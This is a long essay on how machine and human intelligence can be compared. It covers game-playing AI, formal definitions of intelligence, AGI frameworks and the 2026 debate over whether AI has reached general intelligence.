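Tests can hide the ability of general-purpose models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that extra demands in a task can mask what a model is able to do. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are a clear example, because its score depended heavily on whether the harness kept its reasoning.

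Few such explanations apply to KataGo's losses. It had complete information about the board, played under the rules it had trained on and had plenty of time. Extra search made it lose less often but did not prevent the losses, so the second attacker had probably found a real gap in its competence. That gap need not be general, since KataGo still beat every human professional in ordinary play, which requires extensive knowledge of Go.

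People also have blind spots. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. Nobody concludes from this that people can't judge length. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. It argues that critics examine the machine's performance very carefully but hardly examine the supposed human standard.

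A fair comparison between KataGo and a human champion would require an opponent that had trained for an enormous number of games against a frozen copy of the champion, with access to the champion's first thoughts about every position. Nobody can run that experiment, but it might well uncover a few absurd ways to beat the champion. A real champion who lost a large group to such a trick, however, would study the game afterwards and watch for the trick in the next one. KataGo's network doesn't change from game to game, so the trick keeps working until somebody retrains it. A new variation worked even against the retrained versions that Tseng and colleagues tested.

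## What "smarter" can mean when people and machines are compared

The argument from games concludes that AI is generally smarter than people. When we compare people with each other, we rarely need to define "smarter". Because of the general factor, someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, so two teachers with different ideas of intelligence will often pick the same pupils as the smartest. A chess engine beats everyone at one task and can't attempt most others, so whether it is smarter than a person depends on what the word means.

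### Better at everything

In the strictest sense, A is smarter than B if A is at least as good at every mental task and better at one or more. Few people would object to calling A smarter then. But if each is better at something, neither is smarter by this definition. Stockfish plays chess better than any person but is worse than nearly any adult at following a newspaper story, so neither is smarter. Nor is a mathematician smarter than a pocket calculator, because the calculator is faster at long division.

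If being smarter means doing better on every test, we can seldom call even one person smarter than another. Suppose two people are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tests. The chance that one of them wins all ten is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to 2 in 11, but most pairs of people still can't be ranked.

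Adding more tasks makes this worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the list contains every task a computer could set, no way of behaving is worse than another on every task. However foolish a way of behaving is, there is some task on which anyone who departs from it does worse. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who answer yes get the note, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player is answering yes. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

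### A weighted total

To reach a verdict in more cases, we have to let strength at one task make up for weakness at another. The simplest way is to weight each task and add up the weighted scores. Here are invented scores, from 0 to 1, for a chess program and a person.

| Task | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Summarising a report | 0 | 0.9 |
| Planning a journey | 0 | 0.8 |

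With equal weights, the program averages 0.33 and the person 0.77. If chess has a weight of 0.9 and the other tasks 0.05 each, the program averages 0.9 and the person 0.625. So which of them counts as smarter depends on how the tasks are weighted.

If chess has weight w and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the program scores w and the person scores 0.6w + 0.85(1 − w), which are equal when w is 0.68. On this reading, the program is smarter only if chess makes up more than about two thirds of what we count as intelligence.

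The main objection is that the scores don't determine which weights to use. Legg and Hutter call this problem "fundamental" even for tests of people, since different cultures value different abilities. Even the effect of equal weights depends on how the tasks are divided. If we split chess into five events, such as fast games, slow games and endgames, and each player's chess score stays the same in all five, the program averages 0.71 over the seven tasks and the person 0.67. The result also depends on the units. If the chess score were the share of points won against the best engine, the person would score about 0 instead of 0.6, and the program would need a weight of only 0.46 on chess to get the higher weighted average.

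The weight given to each test matters much less when we compare people with each other, because people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. Two sensible sets of weights will therefore rank a group of pupils in much the same order. But specialist programs score so unevenly across tests that the choice of weights can decide whether a program ranks above a person.

### Universal intelligence

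Legg and Hutter tried to derive the weights from a principle. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a job. In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

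where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 30-bit one has a weight of about one in a billion. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers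 and then gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

By this definition, Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, has "very low" intelligence. It earns a high reward in only one environment, and chess has a tiny weight because its rules take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that remembers which action has earned the most after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter consider this ranking reasonable because they want to measure how general a system's ability is.

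Nobody can calculate a person's score to compare with Deep Blue's, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute and acknowledged that building a test from the definition "is not straightforward".

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, because of the simplicity weights, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Describing the task of running a hospital or writing a novel surely takes far more than 100 bits, so skill at either would hardly count.

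A more basic objection is that a program's length depends on the language and computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They reply that the choice makes little difference to complexity, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. If the translator takes 100 bits, no description gets more than 100 bits longer. But each extra bit halves the weight, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

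Someone could even design a language in which the one-bit program "1" stands for chess. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and Deep Blue would be among the most intelligent agents possible. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter had helped devise, is "entirely subjective" in this sense. Ruling out such a language as contrived would require somebody to decide which languages are reasonable, much as somebody had to choose the weights for the three tasks.

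Others object to the simplicity weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly argues that the formula describes who would do best on problems drawn with particular probabilities, and that the result is not universal unless those probabilities are objectively correct.

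### Optimising power

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a related definition of intelligence as a system's power to steer the world towards outcomes it prefers. He measures this power by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good for the system as the one it achieved. A result in the best half scores one bit, a result in the best quarter scores two, and so on. Choosing the best of 35 legal moves in a chess position scores about 5.13 bits, and doing so forty times in a row scores about 205.

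Chess engines are very powerful optimisers within chess, but Yudkowsky reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimising across many domains. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, while a person can watch both and learn to build either. Yudkowsky groups Deep Blue with the bee and the beaver. Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the chess program Deep Fritz is clever only at chess and so is not superintelligent.

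The number of bits depends on how we count the outcomes, which makes it hard to compare domains. If we count a failing firm's survival and closure as two equally likely outcomes, saving it is worth only one bit, less than a single good chess move. Power over outcomes can also come from money or luck. Yudkowsky's answer is to account for the resources a system used. But nobody has a common unit for comparing the time, savings and contacts a person uses to save a firm with the electricity and chips a program uses.

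### Human tests for machines

We can give machines the tests that psychologists give people, instead of looking for a scale that suits every possible mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of an educated adult. It bases its tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard classification of people's broad mental abilities. The tests cover ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

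| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

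Stockfish would score close to zero on the test battery, because it can't read a question, recognise a voice or recall a story, and the battery doesn't test chess. GPT-5's score of 57% is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

The scale also can't show that a machine is smarter than people, because a system can score at most 10% for each ability, however far it surpasses an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following year could not have raised its successors' scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this design because they want to know whether a system has the range of abilities that one educated person has. They describe the AI of 2025 as narrower than educated people overall but "far smarter on some specific tasks".

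A question may also measure one thing in people and another in machines. Repeating a long string of digits is hard for people, who must hold the digits in mind, but trivial for a program that stores them in a file. Legg and Hutter made this point about the memory and arithmetic questions in older intelligence tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues measures the same things in machines as in people, and notes that decades of testing people can't answer it. The meaning of a score also depends on whether the machine may use tools, how much it can store and how the testers phrase the questions.

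### Depth and breadth

The definitions so far each give a single number or verdict. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates performance and generality separately. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they define performance as the depth of a system's capabilities compared with people's, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

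*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, sets out standards for depth. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. For breadth, a system is either narrow or general, and a general system has to reach the standard on most tasks, not just in one field.

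Game programs rank very high for depth and low for breadth. Morris and colleagues class Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow AI (reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, 2024). They put Stockfish and AlphaZero one level higher, as superhuman narrow AI. The general-purpose models of around 2024 reached only "emerging", the lowest level of general AI.

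This fits the contrast between engines and general-purpose models well, and it avoids trading depth against breadth. But it doesn't determine whether a superhuman narrow system is smarter than an emerging general one. Answering that still requires deciding how much depth and breadth should each count.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to having only two grades of breadth. With only two, a program that can only add is classed as narrow, and so is AlphaZero, considered as a training method for three games. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they propose five grades instead, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how much those tasks differ.

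In March 2026 DeepMind published a successor that replaces the levels with a profile of separate abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

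Researchers would draw up a profile by testing the system on unpublished tasks for each faculty. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The profile would give the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. A chess engine would come last on nearly every faculty. Chess might appear among the problem-solving tasks, but only as one of many.

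Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the people. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may outperform a different half on each one. If the faculties were unrelated and the system were just above the median on each, it would outperform only 1 person in 1,024 on all ten. If the correlations between faculties were 0.5, it would outperform 1 in 11. Few people score above the median on all ten, so such a system would be unusually well-rounded, but most people would still outperform it on at least one faculty.

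They also consider a system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty. It would be better than almost everyone at almost everything they measure, which comes close to the strictest reading of "smarter". They would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

So far, the framework contains only invented profiles. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also propose testing each system together with its built-in tools. They admit this is awkward, because a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

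### Is there any single scale?

Some writers think the search for a common scale is a mistake. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has also criticised the common habit in AI research of treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing in a machine.

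We can sometimes tell which of two minds is more intelligent without a precise scale. A mouse has a better sense of smell than a person and finds its way more easily in the dark, but hardly anyone doubts that the person is more intelligent. The mouse would come out ahead only if we gave smell and a few similar abilities nearly all the weight, and nobody has a good reason to do that.

Comparing a person with Stockfish is as easy as comparing a person with a mouse. Stockfish is better at one task, and it would be smarter overall only if little besides chess counted. GPT-6 Astra is much harder to compare with a person. It is far better than most people at mathematics but worse than many at chess, and from one month to the next it keeps only what its harness has saved. Reasonable people could rank it above or below a typical adult, depending on how they weight different abilities.

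Easwaran takes a position between these views. He considers people clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, and probably more general than most bacteria and plants and many animals. But some animals and some artificial systems (including companies, governments, Wikipedia and some neural networks) have abilities so different from ours that neither side counts as more general. On this view, "smarter" is meaningful for only some pairs.

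### The dispute of 2026

By 2026 the main dispute was whether general-purpose models had reached human-level general intelligence. In February four researchers at the University of California San Diego answered yes in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do.

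Chen and colleagues look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). In the university's account of their comment, Erika Johnson explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had met the first two and that the third would be unfair to require, since hardly any person meets it. Nine months later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

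Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* includes some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Models have also won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, worked with mathematicians on proofs and generated scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

Chen and colleagues do not count skill at a single task as general intelligence. They say a pocket calculator lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations". A chess engine would presumably lack it for the same reason.

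Chess does appear in their answer to the objection that models need far more data than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. This contradicts Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. The example is only partly convincing, because most people would guess that the faster master has more talent, even though the two are equally good at chess, and the objection was about something closer to talent than to skill.

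Philosophers raised other objections on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards people, although controlling a body is one of the things people do. Will Conner thought that general intelligence may require forming and pursuing new goals. Chen and colleagues had answered that an always accurate Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. Conner found this far too quick for such a disputed question.

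Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. We can usually tell real fruit in a shop at a glance, but we should look harder if we learn that someone has been making convincing copies. Similarly, Maudlin argues, we may infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know the person has a human brain and isn't getting help, but we can't assume anything comparable about a machine. The comparison is a good reason to examine models more closely, though it doesn't establish what we would find.

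In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same difference. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but we know that language models work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent.

Explaining how a system works doesn't rule out its being intelligent, as McDermott argued about Deep Blue, and Vannacci's argument overlooks this. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain most of its behaviour, such as how it finds a step in a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says we have built very capable systems without understanding why we succeeded.

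The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer. It criticizes the comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

OpenAI added to the dispute when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for journalists with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In OpenAI's demonstrations of office and engineering work, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game. The company said that the model could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return.

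Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, soon announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither executive specified a definition, test or threshold. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would prove either of them wrong.

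The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Brockman on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance and is pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, but he denies that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the new ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are harder to check than in mathematics. He calls this judgement very tentative.

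Part of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In 2022 Marcus defined it as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Chen and colleagues give reliability much less weight, because we call people intelligent despite their false memories and biases. A model that solves hard problems in many fields but sometimes fails at easy ones could therefore meet their standard but not his. Marcus and Brockman also disagree about what Astra can do, and better measurements of how often models fail would help resolve that.

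None of these arguments depends on chess. Chen and colleagues use it only to illustrate a point about learning speed, Brockman pointed to what Astra can do at work, and Marcus asks about tasks that are much more open-ended than a board game.

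## How much evidence game mastery gives, and whether the standard was changed afterwards

For decades chess was the standard example of a task that requires intelligence, but by 2026 neither side in the dispute about AGI relied on it. Many AI researchers see this as part of a pattern in which people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If they are right, critics who reject game mastery as evidence that AI is smarter than people may have changed the standard because they disliked the result.

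### The AI effect

Researchers call this pattern the AI effect. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that each time somebody got a computer to play good draughts or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once researchers understand a piece of intelligence, people call it just a computation. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Alan Turing expected experts to explain away machine intelligence, because we are less tempted to see intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict.

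After Deep Blue's victory, McDermott noticed how many people were rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In 1998 the logician Selmer Bringsjord published "Chess Is Too Easy". *Blues for Deep Blue*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises his argument as being that computers may one day beat grandmasters regularly but will never be the intellectual equals of their creators.

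The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes people's standards. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as morality and personality. The researchers had also expected them to give lower ratings to things machines can do, such as logic and language, but they did not. The result therefore doesn't match McCorduck's complaint, which is that people dismiss what machines can do. The experiment also asked what makes us human, which is a different question from what makes us intelligent.

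### Hofstadter's prediction

The best evidence that the standard was changed afterwards comes from people who said in advance that chess would settle whether a machine was intelligent. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, rather than just chess programs. Such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

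*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes an account from Melanie Mitchell's 2019 book on AI of why Hofstadter thought so. He had learned from Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, that experts recognise a position as a type that calls for a certain kind of strategy. Hearst argued that programs without this general ability to see patterns and grasp abstract concepts would never reach the top. The best programs of the mid-1970s relied on brute-force search and played only like good amateurs, which fitted Hearst's argument.

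Hofstadter began to retreat from his prediction in 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, and said he no longer believed that chess required thought. Writing after that year's match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered the prediction thoroughly disproved by a program that could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

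But Davis also thought the match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which Deep Blue couldn't do. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this advantage, and one did the following year. But if Kasparov's victory in 1996 was evidence that the ability to step back matters, his defeat in 1997 was evidence against it, at least for chess.

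Hofstadter was more willing to accept the result. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. By then he had faced a similar problem with music, which he had considered much deeper than chess. A program called EMI had written a mazurka in the style of Chopin, and many of the faculty at a leading music school mistook it for real Chopin. Hofstadter said the program terrified him, but he did not respond by calling music mere calculation. In 2023 he went further and said language models had made the human mind seem less mysterious to him than when he wrote the book. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, credits him with not inventing reasons why the models' success doesn't count.

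### What a win is worth as evidence

Hofstadter thought chess required general intelligence until a machine won, and then he decided that it didn't, which is an example of the AI effect. Whether changing his mind was reasonable depends on how likely a machine without general intelligence was to win.

Under Bayes' rule, we update the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its chance if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a certain machine has a general mind, and the evidence is that it becomes chess champion. The numbers below are invented.

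| | Before a narrow program had won | Once narrow methods are known to suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a general mind becomes champion | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a narrow program becomes champion | 5% | 90% |
| Factor | 18 | 1 |
| Odds of 1 to 9 become | 2 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Probability of a general mind | 67% | 10% |

News of a champion machine should have greatly impressed someone who held the 1979 view, because it would have raised their probability of a general mind from 10% to 67%. Someone who knows how Deep Blue worked should learn nothing about generality from another machine's win. Both follow the same rule but reach different answers because one knows more about chess.

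One narrow champion is not enough, though, to justify raising the estimate from 5% all the way to 90%. Suppose that in 1979 someone gave an 80% probability to the view that narrow methods had only a 5% chance, and 20% to the view that they had a 90% chance. Deep Blue's victory is 18 times as likely on the second view, so the odds for that view rise from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of about 82%. This person should now give the next narrow program about a 75% chance, so the next champion would still be slight evidence of a general mind, with a factor of about 1.2.

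Deep Blue's victory was strong evidence, but mainly about chess. It also counts against the judgement of people who had been sure that chess needed a general mind, so they should be less confident when they say the same of another task.

The calculation also answers a complaint that Chollet quotes from a writer named Reed, that a person who beat the world chess champion would be considered highly bright, while a machine that does so is not. Chollet replies that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A program can get its skill from its engineers, in which case the intelligence is theirs. In Bayesian terms, a person's win is still some evidence of intelligence, because no person acquires skill the way Deep Blue did. But Chollet goes too far in saying that we can "safely assume" a strong human player is intelligent, because chess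 skill correlates only weakly with reasoning.

A critic may discount a task in this way only if somebody has shown that narrow methods can do it. ARC-AGI-3 recently met this condition, because a system built specially for its contest did well.

### Telling a fair revision from an evasive one

Three questions help to distinguish critics who have learned something from critics who are avoiding an unwelcome result.

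- Did they state the standard before a machine met it? Someone who waits can always choose a task that machines still fail.
- Do they apply it to people too? Psychologists did this with arithmetic. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes how calculating machines led them to give numerical calculation less weight in intelligence tests for people.
- Do they say what would count as success? Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, complains about five experts who mostly held that human and machine intelligence differ fundamentally. They gave examples, such as that people attach meaning to words, but Downes found no explanation of what that involves and suspects that they don't know. Their view may be correct, but it is hard to see what a machine could do to refute it.

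The day after Kasparov lost, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that the result had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent like us, because chess is a formal domain cut off from everyday life. Daniel Dennett accused him of changing his standard, saying that Dreyfus had once claimed no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus denied this. He said he had only reported in 1965 that no computer yet played even amateur chess, and had always held that one could in principle play at championship level.

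Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) does describe only the programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old novice. *AI prediction case study 2* credits him with correctly predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade. But his report also divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that programmers could succeed in only two, which did not include complex games such as chess. He thought that good players depend on "fringe consciousness", a dim awareness of what might be relevant, and that significant progress would need computers "of an entirely different sort". He did call it an empirical question how far programmers could get without such computers. Deep Blue, an ordinary digital computer that relied on search, beat the world champion. Dennett had overstated what Dreyfus wrote, but programmers did overcome a barrier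 that Dreyfus had described, and Dreyfus didn't admit it.

Dreyfus had already drawn his distinction between formal and everyday tasks in the 1965 report, so it was not an excuse invented after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that AI succeeded when the relevant data came down to a few clearly specified alternatives. He applied the distinction to people too, since he thought that human intelligence depends on coping with everyday situations. When Dennett challenged him to name something that a humanoid robot at MIT could never do, he answered that it would not understand natural language if it worked by manipulating symbols according to rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that simulated neurons could not be intelligent. Today's language models are neural networks. They resemble the brain only loosely, but they are even less like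 the rule-based programs he had in mind, so their success does not refute his answer.

Gary Marcus committed himself to more specific tasks as the standard. In his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he distinguished general intelligence from narrow AI such as chess programs and offered Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) published a list of challenges that included reading novels and reliably answering questions about the characters, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage (2024) used the same proof challenge in a second bet.

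AI has in effect met the proof challenge. Claude's part in the checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as impressive as translating a proof from a journal, though a strict judge might still want to see it translate a random sample of published papers.

Marcus had stated his standards in advance and said what would meet them. His 2022 tasks already required reliability, so he added no new demand when he responded to GPT-6 Astra by asking how robust its abilities were. He does less well at applying the same standard to people. Very few adults can convert a research proof into code, and the second bet also requires screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A machine that failed all of these tasks could still be as intelligent as most people. The tasks are fairer tests of whether AI can match experts in many fields.

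### What the games did show

The victories at Go disproved two common beliefs about what machines could learn. One was that a program can't surpass the people whose knowledge it relies on. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go from self-play alone. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, even though that version had started by learning from human games.

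For comparison, the researchers trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. By imitating experts, the other network had learned their mistakes as well as their skill. People have since learned from the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared.

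Many people also believed that Go required an intuition that machines could not have. Players who choose a move by intuition see that it is good without working out what follows. AlphaGo Zero's network could do something similar. With search switched off, the program played the move its network ranked highest, and was rated 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, with search, was rated 3,144 on the same list. By the Elo formula, the network alone would be expected to score about 37% against that version. Hearst was right that recognising patterns is a powerful way to play, but wrong that a chess program couldn't win without it and that only a general mind could have it.

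### From board games to proofs and language models

The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) recorded Mitchell's warning against assuming that narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so that any progress on the first is a step towards the second. She was right about the programs, since nobody gradually extended AlphaZero until it could read. But AlphaZero's methods did spread to other fields.

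AlphaProof is the most direct descendant of AlphaZero. DeepMind built it to prove theorems in Lean, and Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaZero's developers, led the work. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a tree search. Lean takes the place of the rules of chess, and the network trains on the proofs that succeed.

A chess program can generate practice games by playing itself, but AlphaProof needed a supply of problems to practise on. A language model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of formal ones. Even when a translation changed a problem's meaning, the new problem was usually still worth trying to prove or disprove. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. A second program solved a fourth, and the combined score was at the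 level of a silver medal. However, people had translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, use less of AlphaZero's machinery. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained one called R1-Zero. The model wrote several answers to a problem in mathematics or programming, and a program checked whether each final answer was right. Training then made the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. Each answer's credit was

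(reward − average reward of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, whereas in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner. R1-Zero had no human solutions to copy during this phase of training, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

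DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's but gave it up. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the company found it hard to train a network to judge half-finished reasoning. So the main method these models took from game programs was learning from automatically checked results.

Researchers disagree about how much models learn that is new from reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to find answers they could already reach. AlphaZero, by contrast, began with random play. The mathematical results of late 2026 make it less plausible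 that current models have the same limit, although they don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### Could rewards produce general intelligence?

Some of the people behind the game programs drew a much larger conclusion. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They gave the example of a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger, but to do so has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals. Similarly, AlphaZero was trained only to win, and acquired a wide knowledge of openings and tactics as a result.

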